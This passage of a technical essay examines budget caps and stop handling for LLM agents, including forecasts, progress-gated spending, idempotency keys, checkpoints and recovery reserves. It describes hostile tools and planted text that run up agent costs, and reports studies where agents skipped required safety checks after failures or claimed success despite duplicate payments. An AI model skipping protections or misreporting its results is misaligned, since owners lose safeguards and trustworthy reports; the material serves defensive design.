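Updating the cap from recent runs can lower it repeatedly, because the runs it stops are left out of the data used to set the next cap. Suppose a company sets its cap each month at the 95th percentile of cost among the runs that finished the month before. The first cap stops the most expensive 5% of runs, and the next also stops the most expensive 5% of the rest. After 12 months, if nothing else changes, the cap has fallen to about the 54th percentile of the original runs, and nearly half of legitimate runs no longer finish.

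To avoid this, the owner has to assume that an interrupted run needed at least what it had spent, as Chen and colleagues do when they fit their budgets. The owner could also let a small random share of runs continue to a higher limit, to find out how much the expensive ones need. The records should leave out attacked runs, or an attacker could raise the cap by running up costs for a few weeks.

### Forecasts during the run

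A governor can also update its estimate as a run proceeds. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trains a small statistical model on records of past runs to predict how many more tokens a run will use. This predictor accounts for the growing context and needs no extra calls to a language model.

The researchers tested the forecasting method on software problems with GPT-5.4. Forecasts made before a run started were off by an average of 144,000 tokens. Forecasts updated after each call, which covered only the remaining tokens, were off by an average of 80,000, partly because there was less left to predict. The starting forecast included a range meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time, but on tasks the researchers repeated many times, it did so only 82% of the time. After the updates, the range contained the true figure 91% of the time.

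In a replay of 288 recorded runs, a governor using these forecasts cut token use by an average of 21.3% compared with a fixed-budget governor, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay didn't check whether those runs had solved the problem, so some may have ended with a wrong answer.

Forecasts, like caps, become less reliable when the work changes. On unfamiliar kinds of task, forecast errors during a run were 47% larger than the errors in the agent's own cost estimates. After the researchers added 20 examples of the new tasks, the forecast errors were 15% smaller than the agent's. A governor should not raise a run's limit simply because the forecast has risen, since a hostile tool that prolongs the run will also raise the forecast.

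*EET*, by Guo, Xiao and colleagues, describes a system that decides when to stop an agent instead of how much to allow it. The system uses records of earlier attempts at software problems to recognize when further work is unlikely to help. It cut the total cost of three coding agents by 19% to 55% while, according to the researchers, preserving their performance.

### Releasing money on verified progress

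A host can give every run a small budget and release more only after independently confirming progress. This would solve the problem in the 1,000-run example. If runs need verified progress to spend more than $3, and the 100 attacked runs make none, all 100 stop at $3. Raising the cap to $10 for the other runs then gains $1,000 again, at a cost of at most $700.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 24 workflows with the model Mistral Small 4. One version of the host had a fixed cap of 10 cents per task. The other started with a 10-cent cap and could raise it to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent passed milestones that the host had checked. Reports from the agent or its tools could not raise the cap.

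| | Fixed cap | Release on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Most a task was allowed to spend | 10 cents | 16 cents |
| Tasks finished | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks the cap interrupted | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per task | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |

All nine interruptions came after the agent had passed nine of its ten milestones, so the owner paid for nearly all the work on those tasks and received none of them finished. The flexible schedule cost about 34 cents more over the 24 tasks and finished nine more of them, which is less than 4 cents per additional finished task.

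The test doesn't show that the progress checks were responsible, because the flexible schedule also had a higher ceiling. Runs with a fixed cap of 16 cents might have finished just as many tasks. The order of the runs may have mattered too. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-cap run went first, and fixed-cap runs got 42.7% of their input from the cache when they went second, compared with 14.7% when they went first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

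A fairer test would give both versions the same ceiling and include attacks. The advantage of progress checks should appear in the attacked runs, which would stop at 10 cents under the flexible schedule but could reach 16 cents under the fixed one.

A hostile tool can also exploit the checks by helping the agent through nine milestones and blocking the tenth. Each completed milestone would release more of the budget, so the schedule still needs a limit on the total.

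### Telling the agent what it has left

An agent can plan better if the host shows it how much budget remains. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested this on web-search agents. After each tool result, the host added a note of how many searches and page visits the agent had used and how many remained. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching.

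| Searches and page visits allowed (each) | Agent told its budget | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Each extra correct answer cost about $2 when the limit was raised from 10 to 100 and the agent wasn't told, and about 64 cents when the limit stayed at 10 and the agent was told.

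The uninformed agent made poor use of a large budget because it often quit early. With a limit of 100 searches, it made about 14 on average, then stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. When the host reported the unused allowance to it, its accuracy at that limit rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. The gains were modest, between 1 and 2.6 percentage points, but appeared with all three models and all three sets of questions.

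Budget information doesn't always save money. Liu and colleagues report a 31% saving, but that figure compares an informed agent limited to 10 searches with an uninformed one allowed 100. When both were limited to 10, the informed agent cost 31% more because it used more of its budget. The budget note also urged the agent to make the best use of its resources. That makes sense for a hard question, but an agent with an easy question and a generous budget might keep searching unnecessarily.

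Gao and Peng's countdown had a larger effect. To estimate the results without it, they took the unlimited runs and counted every solution that came after the limit as a failure. At the 75th percentile, Claude would have solved 63 problems without the countdown and solved 71 with it. At the 25th percentile, the figures were 24 and 60. An agent told when it has to finish can often finish sooner, so the same cap interrupts far fewer runs.

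With a limit, Gemini solved one problem in 35 turns by finding the fault and adding a single check. Without a limit, it misread an error message, spent dozens of turns on mistaken fixes that caused new errors, and ended with a wrong answer after 82 turns. This is only one problem, and another pair of runs might have gone the other way.

A very tight limit can stop an agent from delivering anything. At the 25th percentile, Gemini produced no code change for 63 of the 100 problems. The tightest limit did not lead to more incorrect changes, whose number went from 25 to 24 for Claude and fell for the other two models. However, the tests would not have caught rushed code that worked but was hard to maintain.

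Gao and Peng also tried starting with a lower limit and granting one extension if the agent ran out of turns. Compared with giving the full allowance at the start, this cut costs by 6% to 24%, and agents solved between one fewer and three more problems. Most of the saving probably comes from agents working faster because they expect an earlier deadline. Gao and Peng attribute it to not wasting turns on easy tasks, but when an agent finishes early, its unused turns cost nothing under either limit.

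Developers now offer this kind of information as a product feature. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown of the tokens left for a whole task, including reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The model uses the countdown to prioritize work and finish in an orderly way. The budget is advisory and, according to OpenRouter's description of the same setting, does not enforce a hard cap. Anthropic's dollar caps for hosted agents do stop spending. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains that a session that reaches its cap pauses with its files and conversation intact, and can continue if the owner raises the cap.

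### Why the agent's judgement is not enough

Agents are too optimistic about their own costs and chances of success. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings, including software problems and a simulated warehouse. At every point in each record, they asked the model that had produced it to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that went on to fail, the models predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

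The models' warnings are still useful. If the host had stopped each run at the model's first warning that the task was impossible, failed runs would have used 28% to 64% fewer tokens, depending on the model, but the success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even the best model at this, GPT-5.2 Instant, produced a warning in only 124 of its 215 failed runs. The other 91 would have continued until something else stopped them. The savings also don't account for the tokens used to prompt the model for a warning at every turn.

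A sensible host would therefore let the agent's judgement shorten a run but never extend it. The owner loses a task if the agent wrongly declares it impossible, but could keep paying indefinitely if the host believes an agent that wrongly says it has nearly finished.

A countdown doesn't remove the need for a cap either. In Gao and Peng's test, the agents received an exact count of the remaining turns, but at the tightest limit they produced no code change for 16 to 63 of the 100 problems. None of these studies tested budget information against a hostile tool. Both the countdown and an attacker's message that one more step will complete the task are text in the model's context, and both can influence its next step. A governor outside the model can refuse the next call regardless of that text.

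The agent's countdown and the enforced cap work best together, with the countdown set a little below the cap. If the cap is $10, the host could tell the agent that it has $9. An agent that slightly overruns the $9 can use what remains of the last dollar to write up its results, and one that ignores the countdown still stops at $10.

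## What happens when the limit is reached

When a run reaches its limit, the host must decide what to do with the unfinished work. Every option has a drawback, and some are possible only if the host has set money aside for them.

### Six ways to respond

| Response | What it costs | What the host needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | The unfinished work, and perhaps the record of an outside action | Nothing |
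| Finish the current call | The rest of that call | A reservation for the whole call |
| Ask for a summary | One more call with the whole history | The price of that call |
| Switch to a cheaper model | The cached history and perhaps some quality | Enough for the new model to process the history |
| Pause for a person | Delay, staff time and usually the cache | A saved copy of the run and someone to answer |
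| Continue with a warning | All further spending | A hard cap at a higher amount |

The simplest response is to stop the agent at once. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports that a run exceeded the turn limit in OpenAI's Agents SDK after the agent seemed to have done part of the work. The developer couldn't retrieve the agent's output or the last tool result, and trying again raised the same error.

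*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) suggests how much a hard stop loses. Agents had five million tokens to turn a model's abilities into something cheaper to run, and 21 of 60 runs used up the budget before the agent submitted its work. When the researchers switched off the stop, some agents improved substantially, although results generally still fell short of the underlying model's. Agents can also stop too early. One submitted 49 answers to a job with millions of items when it still had nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

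Letting the current call finish allows the host to stop the agent cleanly, but the agent may not have produced a result by then. Avilla gave a research agent a 10-cent cap, and the agent stopped at 12 cents after 11 tool calls without writing anything. After Avilla raised the cap, the agent finished its report at a total cost of $1.83.

The host can instead warn the agent shortly before it reaches the limit and ask it to write up what it has. Willison (2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*) describes a setting that keeps Codex working until it reaches a goal or uses up a token budget. According to Vaughan (2026, *Codex CLI /goal*), Codex receives a special prompt when the budget is nearly gone, and then summarises its progress and the remaining work instead of starting new changes. The system in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tells the agent to finish once it has used 90% of its budget.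 If the agent doesn't finish, the system submits its latest output, which may not be its best. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) forces an answer from the evidence so far only if the agent has not yet proposed one.

A fixed fraction such as one-tenth may be too little, because the closing call has to include the whole history. Let f be the most that the closing call could cost after the next step. The governor's check then becomes:

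S + R + c + f ≤ B

For the archive agent with a $10 cap and no caching, a 2,000-token summary after the 21st call costs about 94 cents, bringing the total to $9.67. After the 22nd call, too little money would remain for the summary, so the agent has to read one page fewer to stop in an orderly way. The host also needs to limit the size of tool returns, or a single huge page could make the closing call unaffordable.

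Agents are poor judges of when to start wrapping up. In tests by Lin and colleagues, models generally recognized that a run was failing only in its last fifth.

Switching to a cheaper model saves less than the difference in list prices. With caching, the archive agent's 60th call costs about 11 cents on Fable 5.2. A model that charges $1 per million input tokens would have to process the history from the beginning, so its first call would cost about 30 cents. The switch saves money only if enough calls remain. It may also discard some of the earlier reasoning. Anthropic notes that models older than Fable 5.1 can't read its stored reasoning, so the API drops it.

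Pausing preserves the work, but the pause often lasts longer than the cache. If the archive agent pauses before its 60th call and resumes an hour later, that call costs almost $3. For an unattended run, the best default is probably for the agent to write a summary and then pause, so the owner has something to read when deciding whether to pay for more. Continuing with a warning makes sense when an interruption would do more harm than the extra spending, as long as a higher hard cap remains.

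### Stopping halfway through an action

Suppose an agent sends a $400 payment, and the host shuts down the run before the bank's reply arrives. The bank has made the payment, but the host has no record of it. If someone restarts the run, the agent may pay again, and the host, unlike Ethereum, can't reverse either payment.

The host can avoid some of this danger by refusing the next model call while letting any outside action finish. That doesn't help if the connection fails, so the host also needs a safe way to resume.

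The obvious remedy is for the agent to check the real state before trying again. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, running 25,930 trials with nine models and simulated services such as billing and email. When a service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked first and repeated the action in only 0.5% of trials, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

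Checking failed when the first request was still on its way. The agent found no sign of it and sent another, and then both took effect. The strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of these trials. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a limit on how long a request may take. Until a delayed request arrives, it looks exactly like a lost one, so an agent that eventually retries lost requests will also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

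Waiting helps if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking got the task done exactly once in 84% of trials. It also raised the average time per task to about 50 minutes.

A better remedy is to make the action safe to repeat. The sender attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, and the service carries out at most one request with that label. If the same request arrives again, the service returns the original result. Offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, because agents nearly always used them. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it when they retried. The host should therefore create one key for each intended action and attach it to every attempt.

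*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents, requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its MCP version. In the paper's model, replaying a purchase without a key could repeat both the payment and the order.

If the service has no keys and the host can't establish what happened, a person should decide. When the strongest models in Li's tests had no way to check, they usually asked the simulated operator, and duplicates fell to 13%, compared with about 30% when they could check but had no key. Automatic retries hidden from the model reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents also reported success in 90% of the trials with a duplicate, so their own reports were of little use.

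These trials simulated network faults, not budget stops, but a host that cuts off a request midway creates the same uncertainty.

### Why a checkpoint is not enough

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run from which it can continue. When someone aborts a run in Genkit, a toolkit for building AI applications, Genkit keeps a checkpoint of the finished turns, according to its *Agent error handling*. The owner doesn't have to pay for those turns again.

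But restoring a checkpoint rewinds only the agent, not the outside world. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their reference numbers. After a crash, the software restored the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent then repeated the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treated it as new. This happened in all ten trials with a checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. A dishonest payee who runs one of the agent's tools could cause such a crash on purpose.

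Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent reuse a single-use approval. This happened in two out of two attempts because the service kept no record of which approvals it had already accepted. A budget has the same weakness if its ledger is part of the checkpoint, because restoring the ledger brings back money the run has already spent. The ledger, the idempotency keys and the record of outside actions should stay with the host, where a restore can't change them.

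### Why a retry must not renew the budget

If every retry of a failed run gets a new $10 budget, ten failures can cost $100. An attacker who can make the run fail then controls how much the owner spends. A budget can also reset by accident. Anthropic warns that its advisory countdown for a task returns to the full amount after a host summarises the history, unless the host supplies the amount remaining.

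A run with no money for recovery may lose work that was nearly finished. Bounded Autonomy, the reservation system by Chen and colleagues, handles this with a recovery reserve. The host sets aside 10% of the run's total cap at the start, and no step can use it for ordinary work. All steps share the reserve, nothing refills it, and the whole run gets at most three recovery attempts.

Suppose a run has a cap of one million tokens, with 100,000 in reserve, and one of its steps uses up its own budget:

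1. The host stops ordinary work and accounts for any calls still under way.
2. It checks the business's records to find out which outside actions took effect. It keeps those that succeeded and may retry those that never happened. If it can't establish the outcome of an action, it doesn't repeat it.
3. It uses up one of the three attempts, whether or not the recovery succeeds.
4. It gives the agent a fresh context built from confirmed facts, without any tool results it had held back as suspect.
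5. The agent continues the step, and every model call draws on the reserve. If this attempt uses 60,000 tokens, any later attempts have to share the other 40,000.
6. The host applies the step's original test of completion.

The reserve is part of the cap, so the run still can't use more than a million tokens. If the host gave each of three retries a full new budget, the run could use four million.

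The host allows recovery after only some failures. If the same error keeps returning, the host requires new evidence that another attempt could work before it allows a retry. It also blocks a retry if the user's permission no longer covers the action.

Chen and colleagues tested the reserve with Qwen3.8-Flash under their three attacks. The table averages the results over all attack intensities.

| Attack | Tasks finished with recovery | Tasks finished without recovery | Steps that recovered | Share of the reserve used |
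|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent padding | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| Oversized tool returns | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Induced errors | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

The same system finished 76% of tasks without an attack. Without recovery, its own limits and checks interrupted many runs that could still have finished, and the reserve let a good share of them finish. The reserve helped least with induced errors, where recovered steps often ran into more failures.

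Under the strongest padding attack, the agent without any of the controls finished more tasks than the governed one, so the comparison doesn't show that governed agents finish more tasks in general. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the same 10% would have helped as much if it had been added to the steps' budgets. Each attack interfered with a task at most four times, so three recovery attempts might not be enough against a more persistent attacker.

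### Recovery by a less secure route

An agent that can't continue as planned may look for another way to finish, and that way may skip a safety check. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks with a required protection, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before sending it out. In some runs, they made the protective service fail temporarily.

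Agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs when the failures targeted that service, and in 9 of 247 when the failures came at random points, partly because fewer of the random failures affected the protection. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so an owner who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing.

One model kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs, while another skipped it from the start in 25 of 36. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the average may not apply to current ones.

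Ma and colleagues mention a used-up shared quota as one possible cause of such a failure, so the problem applies to budgets too. If a run has enough money left to send a document but not to scan it, the governor should refuse both. The host can guarantee this by reserving the cost of scanning and sending together. When money runs low, the host should also not cut required checks to save money.

In a further test, Ma and colleagues had the host check that the protection was in place before each sensitive action, and block the action if it was not. No run lost its protection, but blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When the service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, and 21 of 33 when the host also explained what was missing and how the agent could still meet the requirement.

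### Using the cap to switch off the service

The most serious objection to a hard cap is that an attacker can shut down the service by using up its budget. A lower cap makes this easier. Suppose a company's support agent normally costs $80 a day and has a daily cap of $200. An attacker who can make the agent waste $1 per email needs 120 emails to stop it for the day. If the company lowers the cap to $100, the attacker needs only 20.

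Removing the cap keeps the service running only as long as the company can pay. An attacker sending one email a minute would cost it $1,440 a day. The company can make an outage harder to cause in several ways, but none of them can fully prevent one.

Separate budgets for each customer stop one customer from spending everyone's money, but at $5 per customer per day, 24 fake customers can still use up the spare $120. The company can't shrink each allowance until the total is safe, because 1,000 customers would then get only 20 cents each. Separate budgets work best when new accounts are hard to get, for example because they require a payment card.

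Reserving part of the budget for established customers or essential jobs protects that work but leaves less for honest newcomers. An attacker can still draw on the reserve by taking over an established account or by planting hostile text in a document that a real customer sends.

A small cap on runs that read untrusted text limits how much each attack can waste. If each email from a stranger gets a 10-cent budget, an attacker needs to send 1,200 of them to waste $120. However, the cap will also stop runs early for some honest strangers with complicated problems. Telling the agent how small its budget is may also be unwise, because Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a task or do only part of it when the budget is clearly too small. A research agent reads strangers' web pages in almost every run, so the small cap would apply to almost all of its work.

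A person can review a stopped run and release more money. Anthropic's agent for workplace chat, for example, stops when it reaches the organization's spend limit and tells the person who made the request that it couldn't finish. According to Anthropic, that person can then ask an administrator to raise the limit. This separates the person who wants the work done from the person who controls the money, but approval can take a long time at night or on weekends.

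Requiring people to release stopped runs also creates approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests start approving them without reading. If 120 runs stop in a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take four hours. An attacker can create this workload by sending more emails. The host can reduce it by grouping similar requests and showing how each run's cost compares with the usual one. Requests that nobody answers should expire with the run still stopped. Avilla suggests that a supervising program could decide whether to raise a cap, but a program that always agreed would have the same effect as a wallet that refills automatically.

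It is safer to release a fixed amount, such as $20, and let the service stop again when that is gone than to remove the cap. Someone trying to restore a live service may remove the cap while the attack is still going on. A lifted Google Cloud cap can stay off for the rest of the month, and moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps. On Anthropic's hosted agents, removing a session's budget is permanent. If the support company lifted its cap on the 10th and the emails kept coming for another 20 days, it would pay $28,800 for them.
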